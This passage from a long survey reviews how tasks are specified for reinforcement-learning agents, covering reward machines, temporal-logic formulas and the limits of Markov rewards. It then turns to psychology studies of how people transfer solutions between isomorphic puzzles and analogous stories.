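This makes the method cautious. Suppose the suitcase robot has trained only on "at some point be in C" and "at some point hold the suitcase". Its policy for reaching C from B is a single step to the right, which is also the correct first move in the new task. But the training formula didn't prohibit holding the suitcase on the way, so the label doesn't guarantee an empty gripper, and the robot doesn't take the step.

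Because of this caution, the robot never broke an ordering rule in the tests, whereas a neural network trained on the same formulas broke them about as often as a robot acting at random. The 90% figure is an average. Success was close to perfect on formulas with soft orderings or none, where no action can ruin the attempt, and lower on formulas with hard orderings. Liu and colleagues also had a four-legged robot learn two errands in simulation, one with a book and one with a bottle of juice. It then carried out eight new combinations and declined two others, as they had predicted. Preparing the pieces in the large grids took many trial runs from every position, spread over a computing cluster, and the pieces apply only to the map on which the robot learned them.

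A formula that names individual objects also becomes unwieldy when their number changes. If a robot has to visit every room of a ten-room hotel before it picks up the suitcase, an ordinary reward machine may need a state for each combination of rooms visited, up to 1,024 of them. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with first-order logic, which can refer to all objects of a kind at once. Its robot moves around a grid of coloured checkpoints, and a single transition can require the robot to have visited all the yellow ones. A program infers the reward machine from the events the robot observes, so the designer doesn't have to write it.

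Both the program and an earlier method that names each object learned the correct machine on a simple task with two yellow checkpoints. A longer task required visiting any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones and one particular checkpoint in a set order. The earlier method ran out of time on this task, while the program learned a machine that worked as well as a handwritten one.

Ardon and colleagues then reused the machine from the simple task, unchanged, in grids with four and six yellow checkpoints, and the robot learned much faster than when it started from scratch. They kept only the policy for walking to the final goal and retrained the one for visiting yellow checkpoints, using the old version as a starting point. The smaller machine does not make the learner's problem smaller, because the robot still needs one yes-or-no flag per checkpoint to remember where it has been, which gives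 64 combinations for six checkpoints.

### What a reward cannot express

A plain reward cannot express the suitcase task because the robot has to remember something. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found that such rewards can fail even when every acceptable behaviour is a policy without memory. For instance, if a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, there may be no reward that makes exactly those policies the best.

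The following example has the structure of one of theirs. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms and lights a red or a green lamp in each before moving on. The colours in the two rooms must differ, but either may come first. Let r₁ and g₁ be the rewards for red and green in the first room, and r₂ and g₂ those in the second. The four policies earn the following per round:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
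|---|---|---|
| red, then green | yes | r₁ + γg₂ |
| green, then red | yes | g₁ + γr₂ |
| red in both | no | r₁ + γr₂ |
| green in both | no | g₁ + γg₂ |

The two acceptable rows add up to r₁ + g₁ + γ(r₂ + g₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general condition under which a set of policies can be the full set of best policies for some reward. The set must contain every policy that can be built by choosing independently in each state from that state's allowed actions. The rule "red here only if green there" fails this condition because the choice in one state depends on the choice in another. Memory solves the problem again, since a machine that stores the last colour can give a reward of 1 for each change of colour.

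Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or establishes that none exists. When they applied it to randomly chosen tasks in small environments, they found that some tasks were inexpressible under almost every setting. More importantly for transfer, they prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which building a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write its reward in advance.

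These results bear on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals this holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (everything the agent observes and does) and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

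Four of the conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- The preferences rank every pair of options, if only as equally good.
- They don't run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third option into two lotteries doesn't change which is better.
- Between a better and a worse option there is always a lottery that is exactly as good as an option ranked in the middle.

The new condition is that putting the same first step before two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. This factor is the discount for that step.

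The suitcase task violates the condition about time. Fetching the suitcase straight away and standing still both fail to complete the task, so neither is better. After a visit to C, fetching the suitcase completes the task and standing still doesn't, so fetching is better. Multiplying by a factor can't produce this preference, because the difference in value without the visit is zero. If the observations include the machine state, fetching the suitcase after a visit to C no longer looks the same as fetching it without one, and the difficulty disappears. Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty with tasks like the lamp task to the same condition.

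Other goals violate the conditions taken from the theory of rational choice. An example is delivering as fast as possible while keeping average damage within a limit, because mixing in a safe option can bring a fast but rough policy back within the limit. More memory wouldn't make a single reward fit such a goal. The hypothesis therefore holds for goals that meet the conditions, and whether a goal meets them can depend on what the designer includes in the state.

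### Moving the end of the task into the discount

The step-by-step discount in this theorem comes from *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017), which joins task descriptions in a different way. It separates the world (states, actions and probabilities) from the task, which consists of a reward, a discount for every transition, the policies under consideration and a weight for how much each state matters. A task that ends and a task that runs forever can then share one world. In the suitcase example, the designer sets the discount to 0 on the drop in C, so later rewards don't count towards that delivery, and the robot can go straight on to the next one.

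In White's example, a taxi loses extra points for turning, and twice as many with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 on the pick-up transition, the taxi minimised its turns on the way to the passenger, then had to make more afterwards, and scored −8. With a discount of 0.1 there, it took the onward journey into account and scored −7.7. When White attached the discount of 0 to a state instead of a transition, the taxi stayed around the pick-up point and never delivered anybody.

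A discount of this kind depends only on the current transition, so it can't record whether the robot visited C earlier. White's formalism unifies tasks that end with tasks that continue, and a designer can combine it with a reward machine, which lets a task depend on the past.

### Formulas without a deadline

The suitcase formula requires delivery but sets no deadline, which makes it hard to guarantee that a learner will succeed. The standard guarantee is that a learner will very probably find a nearly optimal policy within a number of trials that can be stated in advance. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that this guarantee is possible for every finite-horizon formula but not for any infinite-horizon formula, meaning one for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is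 satisfied.

For example, suppose the robot must never drop the suitcase, and a certain grip slips with an unknown probability on each step. If that probability is zero, the grip holds forever, but if it is one in a million, the robot is certain to drop the suitcase eventually. Telling these two cases apart takes about a million trials, and the true probability could be even smaller, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. If the robot has to hold on for only 1,000 steps, however, a grip that slips once in a million steps fails at most 0.1% of the time, so mistaking it for a perfect grip hardly matters.

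A designer can restore the guarantee by adding a deadline, such as delivery within 100 steps. Discounting also makes the distant future negligible, though it can favour speed over reliability. The theorem covers the worst case, so some knowledge of the actual environment may be enough. For example, suppose the designer knows that the grip either never slips or has at least a 1% chance of slipping at each step. A grip that can slip would then have less than a 5% chance of lasting 300 steps without slipping.

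### Who supplies the events

A reward machine relies on a labelling function to report events accurately. In the work of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the designer supplies this function. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages rely on handwritten detectors that read the state of a simulator. Such a detector can look up which room a simulated robot is in, but a real robot has to recognise room C from camera images. Programs can often translate plain English into a formula, as Li and colleagues note, but the formula does not describe what room C looks like.

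Wrong labels can change how much reward the robot earns. Suppose rooms A and C look alike and the detector reports C when the robot enters A. The machine moves to "C visited", and the robot can pick up the suitcase at once and deliver it in five actions. It earns 0.656 instead of the 0.531 for doing the task properly, so a good learner will settle on the wrong behaviour. The error can have this effect without occurring every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the detector reports C on more than about 30% of the steps spent in A, the best policy is to go to A and wait for that error. If the detector never recognises C, every pick-up counts as a failure and the robot earns nothing.

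A planner with the fact visited(C) would still send the robot to C, because in its model the fact follows from the rule for moving, not from the camera. The planner fails when its rules are wrong, as in the Minecraft-like world.

Li and colleagues replace the handwritten detectors with a classifier trained on recordings that the designer must provide, with each step correctly labelled. The robot can then practise any task whose reward machine uses the same symbols, computing its own rewards. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics task, it learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings. Methods that tried to learn the meaning of whole instructions at once failed to do so. During practice, the classifier is the robot's only check on its success, so the robot would not detect the error if the classifier confused A with C.

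Even a correct detector can become out of date. In *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025) describe a pipe-inspection robot for which a rough look is enough on a routine day but not in an emergency. The formula is the same in both cases, but the right behaviour differs, so the task has changed. A robot trained with one fixed criterion would have to learn again. Hatanaka and colleagues instead give the criterion to the policy as a separate input and vary it during training. In simulation, their method did better than other methods that train one policy for many tasks, although the designer still had to define beforehand which criteria the robot might meet.

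## People asked to state the same task as a goal and as a reward

The conversions described so far require some mathematical training. People without that training also state tasks, and they can be tested for two abilities. The first is using both forms, for example by writing a correct goal and a correct reward for the same errand. The second is transfer, which means carrying what they know about the task from one form to the other. Someone who works out the errand afresh each time can use both forms without any transfer.

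Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. A goal's syntax is the form in which an agent holds it, and its semantics is the ranking of behaviours it stands for. Two forms can stand for the same ranking but differ in how easy they are to use. Eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal, but planning is easier to start from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

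### Writing and reading objectives for a robot

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested both forms on 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen wrote objectives and fifteen predicted behaviour from them. Each person worked in three simulated settings: a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that fetches a passenger and must keep its battery charged. Each setting had six or seven facts and four or five actions, including one that ended the task.

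The writers watched a video of the behaviour they had to specify. For the goal, they chose the facts to be achieved. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for pairs of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Everyone wrote a goal and a reward in every setting, which produced 45 of each.

Rani and colleagues marked a goal by comparing it with the correct list of facts. For a reward, they computed the best behaviour under the participant's table and checked whether it matched the video. They also looked for two flaws:

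- An objective is underspecified if other behaviours are equally good under it. Suppose there are two suitcases in room A and the video shows the robot taking the red one first. The goal "both in C" is underspecified, because the other order is just as short.
- An objective is overspecified if it singles out the right behaviour but a smaller one would do so too. The goal "suitcase in C and robot in C" is overspecified, because the robot is in C anyway when it drops the suitcase.

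An underspecified task can let a system do something the writer didn't want, while an overspecified one can stop it from finding a better solution. The marking was more lenient towards rewards, because an underspecified reward counted as correct and a goal with a missing fact did not.

| Answers in the main study | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 | 16 |
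| Correct but underspecified | – | 4 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 24 |
| Share correct | 17.8% | 46.7% |

Without the four underspecified rewards, the share of correct rewards falls to 37.8%, still more than twice the share for goals. The most frequent mistake was to list intermediate facts as goals. For example, a participant might ask for the robot to be holding the suitcase because it did so halfway through the video, although it had put the suitcase down by the end, and no plan could then reach the goal.

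Rewarding an intermediate step does less harm than including it in a goal, provided the robot can't collect the points repeatedly. Rani and colleagues prevented repeated collection by using settings in which agents could not get stuck in loops, but the participants' goals had no similar safeguard.

Many participants may have known what the robot should achieve but misunderstood what the list of facts was for. In a follow-up with five new people, the videos also showed when each fact became false. This time 11 of 15 goals (73.3%) and 10 of 15 rewards (66.7%) were correct. These differ by one answer, and with so few people the result is consistent with a true gap of 25 percentage points in either direction.

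In another follow-up, 15 people gave scores to facts alone, without actions, and only for the suitcase setting. They got 66.7% right both as goals and as rewards. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions had made rewards easier to write in the main study. Their figures don't support this well, because people got more rewards right without actions than with them, and the follow-up used a different mix of settings.

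Rewards took more effort to write than goals. In the main study, people spent 149 seconds on a reward and 82 on a goal, and rated the mental demand at 12.7 and 9.4 out of 20. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these differences because they treat the 45 answers as independent, although only 15 people gave them. Part of the extra time probably came from the size of the table, which had at least 24 cells. When each fact needed only one score, the time gap shrank from 67 to 36 seconds.

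People's preference for a formulation is a poor guide to how well they use it. Most participants found goals easier and more intuitive than rewards. They also rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards, where higher numbers appear to mean greater success, but they got 82% of the goals wrong.

The other 15 participants read a correct goal or reward and chose the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for rewards, and took about the same time on each. The test could hardly have revealed a difference because both scores were so close to perfect. All the settings were deterministic and small enough for a person to read every fact. The results don't show how people would cope with hundreds of facts, or with a gripper that sometimes slips, where the writer of a reward has to weigh speed against reliability.

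This study measured the use of both forms. It could also have measured transfer, by checking whether people who wrote the goal for a setting before the reward wrote better rewards than people who started with the reward. Rani and colleagues randomised the order to balance out such effects and report the results for both orders together.

### The claim that rewards express more than goals

Rani and colleagues also argue that rewards can express behaviours that goals cannot. Suppose a new door connects A directly to C, but the owner wants the robot to carry the suitcase through B. No goal produces this behaviour, because the direct route ends in the same state and is shorter. To prove that some reward allows it, they set every score to zero. All behaviours then earn the same, so the route through B is among the best, but so is leaving the suitcase in A. By their own definition, this reward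 is underspecified. An empty goal would also allow the route through B if the planner didn't have to find the shortest plan, since every plan satisfies an empty goal.

A stronger proof would need a reward that makes the wanted behaviour better than every other, which is the standard Abel and colleagues apply. In this example, one such reward gives 10 points for ending the task with the suitcase in C and −1 for using the new door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through B earns 5.90 and the direct route earns 5.75. A general method, used in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, is to assign 0 to the wanted actions in each state and −1 to all others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that this method can make any policy without random choices the only optimal one.

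The general method scores every state-action pair separately, whereas the tables in the experiment add up scores for separate facts, so they cannot single out some behaviours. Suppose a robot can switch on a lamp with either hand, and the lamp goes out whenever the robot picks up or puts down one of two bags. The robot should use its left hand when carrying exactly one bag and its right hand when carrying both or neither. If the facts record only where each bag is and whether the lamp is on, the left hand's advantage in score over the right, added up over the two states with one bag, equals its total over the other two states. The behaviour requires the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, so no table can produce it. A stronger theorem would have to exclude such behaviours or allow scores for combinations of facts.

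The same feature is also a problem for a second claim, that any correct goal becomes a correct reward if the robot gets a point for each goal fact that holds when it ends the task. Suppose the goal in the original three rooms is that the suitcase is in C, the gripper is free and the robot is back in B. Two of these facts hold at the start, so ending the task at once earns 2 points. Finishing the job takes six actions and earns only 3 × 0.9⁶ = 1.59 points after discounting, so the best policy is to quit at the start. A discount factor above about 0.935 fixes this case. Neither problem affects the experiment's results, because Rani and colleagues computed the behaviour from each participant's actual table.

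### Games that people invent

In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and invented a game for one player. In their own words, they wrote how to play it in one text box and how to score it in another. One game gave a point for each ball that hit a wall and came back to the player.

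The researchers translated 98 games by hand into a programming language that they derived from PDDL by adding new elements. One part of each program recognises events in play and their order, and another turns them into points. An interpreter modelled on reward machines can run the program on a recording of play to calculate the score. The games shared many components, with the five most common structures making up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once.

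Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new programs, and 100 people rated its games alongside the human ones. Generated games of the same general type as a human game got similar ratings. Raters found games of types that no participant had invented less fun and less human-like. The language therefore captures much of what makes such games sensible, but this is only indirect evidence that people represent goals as programs. The instructions required a scoring system, and the researchers left out several games that were unclear or too complex to model, so the collection favours games that suit the format.

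The same group came closer to comparing the two forms in Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. People invented goals for a game in which they launched a ball, stated each goal in words and as a list of points, and then demonstrated it with at least six shots. The 394 goals show that people can supply both forms, but the two versions don't always match. One participant described the goal as getting the ball over a conveyor and into a bin, but in the list of points also deducted 5 for hitting a portal. Everyone wrote both versions, so the study can't show whether having one helped with the other.

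### Learning from outcomes that count only because of the goal

People also have to learn under objectives that others give them. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) reports six experiments on this. In each block of trials, participants saw six pictures repeatedly and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each. In some blocks, a correct key earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the nongoal, and the correct key made the goal image appear. This image was a reward only because of its label. The rest of the task was the same, so the two kinds of block differed almost only in how the objective was expressed.

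People could learn from the images, but less well than from points. When the goal image changed on every trial, they chose the right key 67% of the time, compared with 80% for points. When one pair of images stayed the same, they chose correctly 77% of the time with images and 80% with points, and by the end of a block there was no significant difference.

The number of goals also affected learning. In an experiment with one to four pairs of images per block, people learned the keys less well the more pairs there were, even though only one pair was relevant on any trial. They could still recognise the goals. They pressed a separate key to collect each goal image, and did so about as accurately with four pairs as with one.

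Molinaro and Collins explain these results with a process they call compression. At first, people hold the current goal in working memory, the limited store for information in immediate use, and compare each outcome with it. This uses capacity that they also need for learning the keys. If the goals stay the same and have something in common, people can replace them with a simple rule, such as "goal images are purple", and keep it in long-term memory.

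To test this, they used figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks one feature was enough to tell goals from nongoals, while in others people had to consider all three. Both kinds of block had the same number of figures, shown equally often, but people learned the keys better when one feature was enough. Repetition alone didn't produce this benefit in another experiment, where accuracy was 66%, 61% and 64% when the same goal images came back on 75%, 50% and 25% of trials. Consistent labels did help. Accuracy was 62% when an image's label never changed, compared with 55% when the image was the goal on half of its trials and the nongoal on the other half.

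The compression remains an inference. Molinaro and Collins did not directly observe a rule entering long-term memory, and they leave open how the brain would carry out the compression. People also made more mistakes in recognising goals when all three features mattered. These mistakes did not correlate significantly with the loss in learning (the correlation was 0.17), but a study with 51 participants could easily miss a modest link.

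These experiments measured how well people learn with each kind of feedback, but didn't test whether they carry a solution from one kind to the other. A transfer test would keep the pictures, replace the points with goal images partway through, and change some of the correct keys so that people couldn't succeed just by pressing the keys they remembered.

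## People given the same puzzle in a different story

Psychologists have often measured transfer by giving people two puzzles in turn, with the same structure but different stories, and comparing their results on the second with those of people who saw only that one. Such puzzles are called isomorphs because they have the same states and the same moves between them. Practice on one isomorph often helps little or not at all with the next, which suggests that people do not easily recognise a structure they have met before.

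### Disks, monsters and globes

The best-known example is based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) uses a version with three disks in which larger disks lie on top of smaller ones. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and only to a peg where it will be the largest. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so the puzzle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

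In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote stories with the same 27 states about three monsters and three globes. The aim is for each monster to hold a globe of its own size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two of them:

- In the passing story, monsters hand globes to each other. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and nobody may pass a globe to a monster holding a larger one.
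- In the changing story, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change, and no globe may change to the size of a larger monster's globe.

In the passing story, the monsters correspond to the pegs. In the changing story, they correspond to the disks, and the three possible globe sizes correspond to the pegs. The table shows the same position and moves in all three versions.

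| | Disks | Passing story | Changing story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Large and medium disks on the left peg, small disk on the middle peg | Small monster holds the large and medium globes, medium monster the small one | Large and medium monsters hold small globes, small monster a medium one |
| Legal move | Large disk to the right peg | Large globe to the large monster | Large monster's globe becomes large |
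| Illegal move | Medium disk to the right peg | Medium globe to the large monster | Medium monster's globe becomes large |

People did not find these versions equally hard, although they are the same problem for a planner. Hayes and Simon found in 1977 that people took about twice as long to solve the changing story as the passing story. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of isomorphs and found that people took up to 16 times as long on the hardest as on the easiest, the original puzzle with disks. In this research, people averaged under two minutes for the disks, about 14 minutes for passing globes and about half an hour for changing them.

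### Why some stories are harder

All the isomorphs have the same number of states and the same shortest solution length, so the difference must come from how people handle the rules. To check a move in the passing story, the solver compares two globes. People did this faster when one monster held both globes than when two monsters held them, probably because with two monsters they had to keep one globe in mind while looking at the other. In the changing story, they also had to imagine the new size before comparing it with anything.

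These delays are too short to add up to half an hour. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the rest to a long first phase, in which people moved slowly, made illegal moves and ended up as far from the goal as they had started. This phase took up most of the time, and harder stories made it longer. In the last minute or so, people went almost straight to the solution, at about the same speed in every story.

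This is because people cannot plan even two moves ahead until they know the rules well. Suppose the medium monster is holding the large globe and should get the medium one. The solver first has to plan to move the large globe elsewhere, while remembering why. Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model with room for about five items in working memory. At first, the two rules about which globe may move and where it may go take up three and four items in the passing story, and four and five in the changing story. One rule of the changing story can therefore fill working memory, leaving no room to imagine the globes. Each time the model breaks a rule, it rereads the rule and has some chance of storing it as one item from then on, which makes room for planning.

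The model behaves much as people do, but this match isn't an independent test because its designers took the loads partly from human data and chose the memory limit themselves. John Anderson, another cognitive psychologist, explained the two phases by the relative effort of two strategies, moving to whatever state looks closer to the goal and planning through subgoals.

Zhang and Norman add that people don't need to remember some rules. With real disks, nobody has to learn that only the top one can move, because it is in the way of the others. In a version with cups of coffee, some illegal moves would spill the coffee. They call such rules external and varied how many of the puzzle's rules were external. The puzzle was generally easier with more external rules. The medium also mattered in *Thinking With a Mouse*, where people who could move the pieces on a screen solved the changing story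 in half the time that others needed with pencil and paper.

Changing a puzzle's wording can give a person more to remember. Comparing solution times can't by itself show that people fail to transfer, because someone who had never seen another version would also find the changing story hard.

### Practice on one puzzle before another

Direct tests of transfer gave mixed results, and researchers disagree on how to describe some of them. Gick and Holyoak (1980) cited Hayes and Simon's study as evidence of positive transfer between isomorphs, but Bassok and Holyoak (1989) listed it among studies with little or no transfer. Both descriptions could be fair if practice helped, but far less than it could have. A person who had solved the disk puzzle and saw the connection could translate the changing story into disks and might save most of the half hour. Luger and Bauer (1978), in *Transfer effects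 in isomorphic problem situations*, also found that solving one puzzle affected performance on a structurally identical one immediately afterwards.

Reed, Ernst and Banerji tested two river-crossing puzzles in 1974. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals cross in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank with any missionaries on it. In the other, three married couples cross, and no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there. *Transfer in Problem Solving* (Fiszman, 1977) reports that solving one puzzle didn't help with the other unless the experimenters explained how the two were related. Even then, it helped only people who had solved the couples puzzle first. Most participants said they made little or no use of the first puzzle.

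The direction of transfer makes some sense, because the two puzzles are not exact isomorphs. Replacing the husbands with missionaries and the wives with cannibals turns every solution of the couples puzzle into a solution of the missionaries puzzle. In the opposite direction, the solver still has to work out which wife travels with whom. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon likewise found more transfer from harder puzzles to easier ones.

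Transfer can be one-sided for reasons other than difficulty. Bassok and Holyoak taught students either an algebra topic or a physics topic that uses equations of the same form. Students who had learned the algebra could often apply it to the physics problems, but those who had learned the physics almost never transferred it to algebra. Bassok and Holyoak concluded that students learn the procedures taught in algebra as applicable to any content, but learn those taught in physics as specific to motion. Transfer from algebra also fell when they embedded the physics problems in a discussion of motion.

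### The fortress and the tumour

These studies do not show at which step transfer fails. A person may not notice that an earlier problem is relevant, or may notice but be unable to work out how the two problems correspond. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, found a way to distinguish these two failures.

Their target was the radiation problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays harm neither. One solution, which few people think of without help, is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour.

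Before trying the problem, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on every road will explode under a large force. He divides his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays, the fortress to the tumour, and the small groups to the weak rays. The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army, while the rays would destroy the tissue around the tumour.

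Gick and Holyoak ran five experiments. The table shows the share of people who proposed rays from several directions, including incomplete versions of the idea.

| Preparation | Number of people | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Read the fortress story and were told to try using it | 47 | 76% |
| Worked out the general's plan themselves and were told to try using it | 22 | 41% |
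| Memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Memorised the same three stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

Comparing the last two rows separates noticing that a story is relevant from mapping it onto the problem. People given the hint were told only that one of the stories might help, so they still had to pick the story and match its parts to the medical problem, and 11 out of 12 managed. Those without the hint remembered the story equally well but mostly didn't think to use it. The figure of 20% may even be too high, because two of the three people it represents gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories.

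When people had only one story to memorise, 41% found the solution before any hint. Another group started on the radiation problem, read the story, and then returned to the problem. They did no better, even though they were already looking for the answer when they read the story that contained it. Across both groups, 76% found the solution either before or after the hint.

Mapping was easier than noticing here, but it still depended on the story. In one version, the general sends his troops down different roads for a parade instead of an attack. The solution is nearly the same, but the problem it solves is less like the doctor's, and the success rate with a hint fell from 76% to 49%. The radiation problem needs just one main idea. Gick and Holyoak suggest that puzzles with many separate moves may overload memory during mapping, which might explain why telling people how the river-crossing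 puzzles were connected helped so little in one direction.

A remembered story can also lead people to the wrong answer. When participants read a version in which the general dug a tunnel to the fortress, eight out of ten proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43% in the other conditions, although the problem ruled out operations. People who had read the original fortress story also proposed fewer other solutions, averaging 1.17 against 2.12 for those who had read no story. Someone designing an agent to reuse old solutions would have to consider both effects.

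### Being reminded of the right example

People seem to search their memories largely by what a problem is about. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987), students read about the radiation problem and its solution in their psychology textbook. Three to seven days later, in what they took to be an unrelated experiment, they had to repair the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Without a hint, 81% proposed several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbook didn't cover the radiation problem.

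This is much more transfer than the fortress story produced, even after a delay. Holyoak and Koh argue that a laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. The textbook students had also discussed the problem in class and seen an illustrated explanation, so they may have learned it better. A second experiment separately varied superficial similarities and similarities that mattered to the solution. Both affected whether people used the example unprompted, but once people knew it was relevant, the similarities that mattered to the solution had the greater effect. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus similarly argue that people who fail to use a story have usually stored it but can't access it, and that subject matter often reminds people of an earlier case.

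One remedy is to have people compare two examples. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, gave some participants a second story, in which firefighters put out a large blaze from several sides, and asked how it resembled the fortress story. Both before and after a hint, these people found the medical solution more often than those who had read one relevant and one irrelevant story. Asking people to summarise a single story, or stating its principle for them, had helped little.

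Gick and Holyoak think that comparison leads people to form a schema, a general description of the kind of problem and its solution, such as "if one large force would do damage on the way, send several small ones from different sides". A new problem can then remind people of the schema even if it doesn't involve armies or fires. People who wrote better descriptions of what the stories shared also transferred more. Part of that correlation may reflect general ability, but the instruction to compare also has its own effect. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation strategies to novices and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

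### Do laboratory studies understate transfer?

Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the radiation experiment and again found that people did significantly better with a hint. Without one, they did no better than people who had read no story. Holyoak and Koh cite work by Spencer and Weisberg, who found no transfer to the radiation problem when they put a delay or a change of setting between the story and the problem.

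Critics reply that such experiments are contrived. Participants encounter a story once, in a memory test that encourages them to attend to its exact wording, and must then notice that it is relevant to a medical problem. Everyday knowledge is usually more familiar, and people often encounter it in the situations where they need it. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* contrasts the laboratory work on isomorphs with a tradition that studies learning in its social and material setting.

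Some results support the critics. The lightbulb study shows that unprompted transfer can be common when the example is well learned and the subject matter is close. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people problems they couldn't solve, and later showed them helpful analogies without saying they were relevant. People solved more of the problems after the analogies than after unrelated tasks. This differs from Gick and Holyoak's finding that starting on the problem first made no difference, so the order alone probably doesn't determine whether people use an analogy.

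*Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* argues that failures to transfer need explaining whether or not the task is artificial, because students in school also study a worked example and then face problems that may look quite different. Everyday impressions are also a poor check on the experiments, because people remember the analogies that helped them and have no record of the ones they missed. On the present evidence, the claim that people transfer well is too broad. They often do so when the new problem resembles the old one on the surface, when somebody points out the connection, or when they have compared several examples. Most people fail to transfer a solution when they have seen only a single example from a distant subject and get no hint.

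### Choosing what to include in a plan

Memory load and surface similarity both matter because people work from their own mental version of a task, which may omit much of the original. In 2022, Ho and colleagues proposed a theory called value-guided construal, in which people choose this version by weighing how useful it is for planning against how much they have to keep in mind.

Suppose a maze has two obstacles. One blocks the obvious route, so a plan that ignores it takes 14 steps instead of 10. The other is in a far corner and affects no sensible route. If keeping an obstacle in mind counts as one extra step, the total is 14 with neither obstacle in mind, 11 with only the first, 15 with only the second and 12 with both. The best representation therefore contains only the first. Ho and colleagues asked people about the obstacles in mazes they had just solved and found that their awareness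 and memory broadly matched such predictions.

The theory doesn't explain how people find the right simplification. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible combinations, and comparing a plan for each would be more work than making one plan with all seven. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) investigated whether visual attention provides a shortcut. They reanalysed two of Ho's datasets and ran a new in-person experiment with eye tracking. Participants steered through mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each one.

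In the first dataset, people were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of the two nearest to it (regression coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29), and less aware of it if they were aware of the two farthest away (−0.13 for both). This held for both relevant and irrelevant obstacles, and after the researchers controlled for the theory's predictions. People's reports also came closer to the ideal representation when most of the relevant obstacles were in one half of the maze, left or right, than when they were spread over both. Both the position of information on the page and its usefulness therefore influence what people plan with.

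People differed considerably in how far their awareness spread, and those with the strongest spread also divided obstacles most sharply into ones they noticed and ones they didn't. The study relies on what people said after finishing each maze, which may differ from what they had in mind while planning. In its published assessment of the work of da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, the journal eLife calls the methods and statistics convincing but adds that the authors could refine how they define and model attention. Nobody in these experiments had to carry a solution from one maze to another, so the link to transfer is indirect. However, if people leave the features that two problems share out of their first picture of them, they will have little to recognise later.

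## People told the rules and people who learn them by trial

Everybody in the puzzle experiments read the rules before starting, but people often have to discover the rules themselves. This difference is the change of access from the suitcase example. Psychologists have studied its effects with a task made of two successive choices and with simple gambles.

### The two-step task

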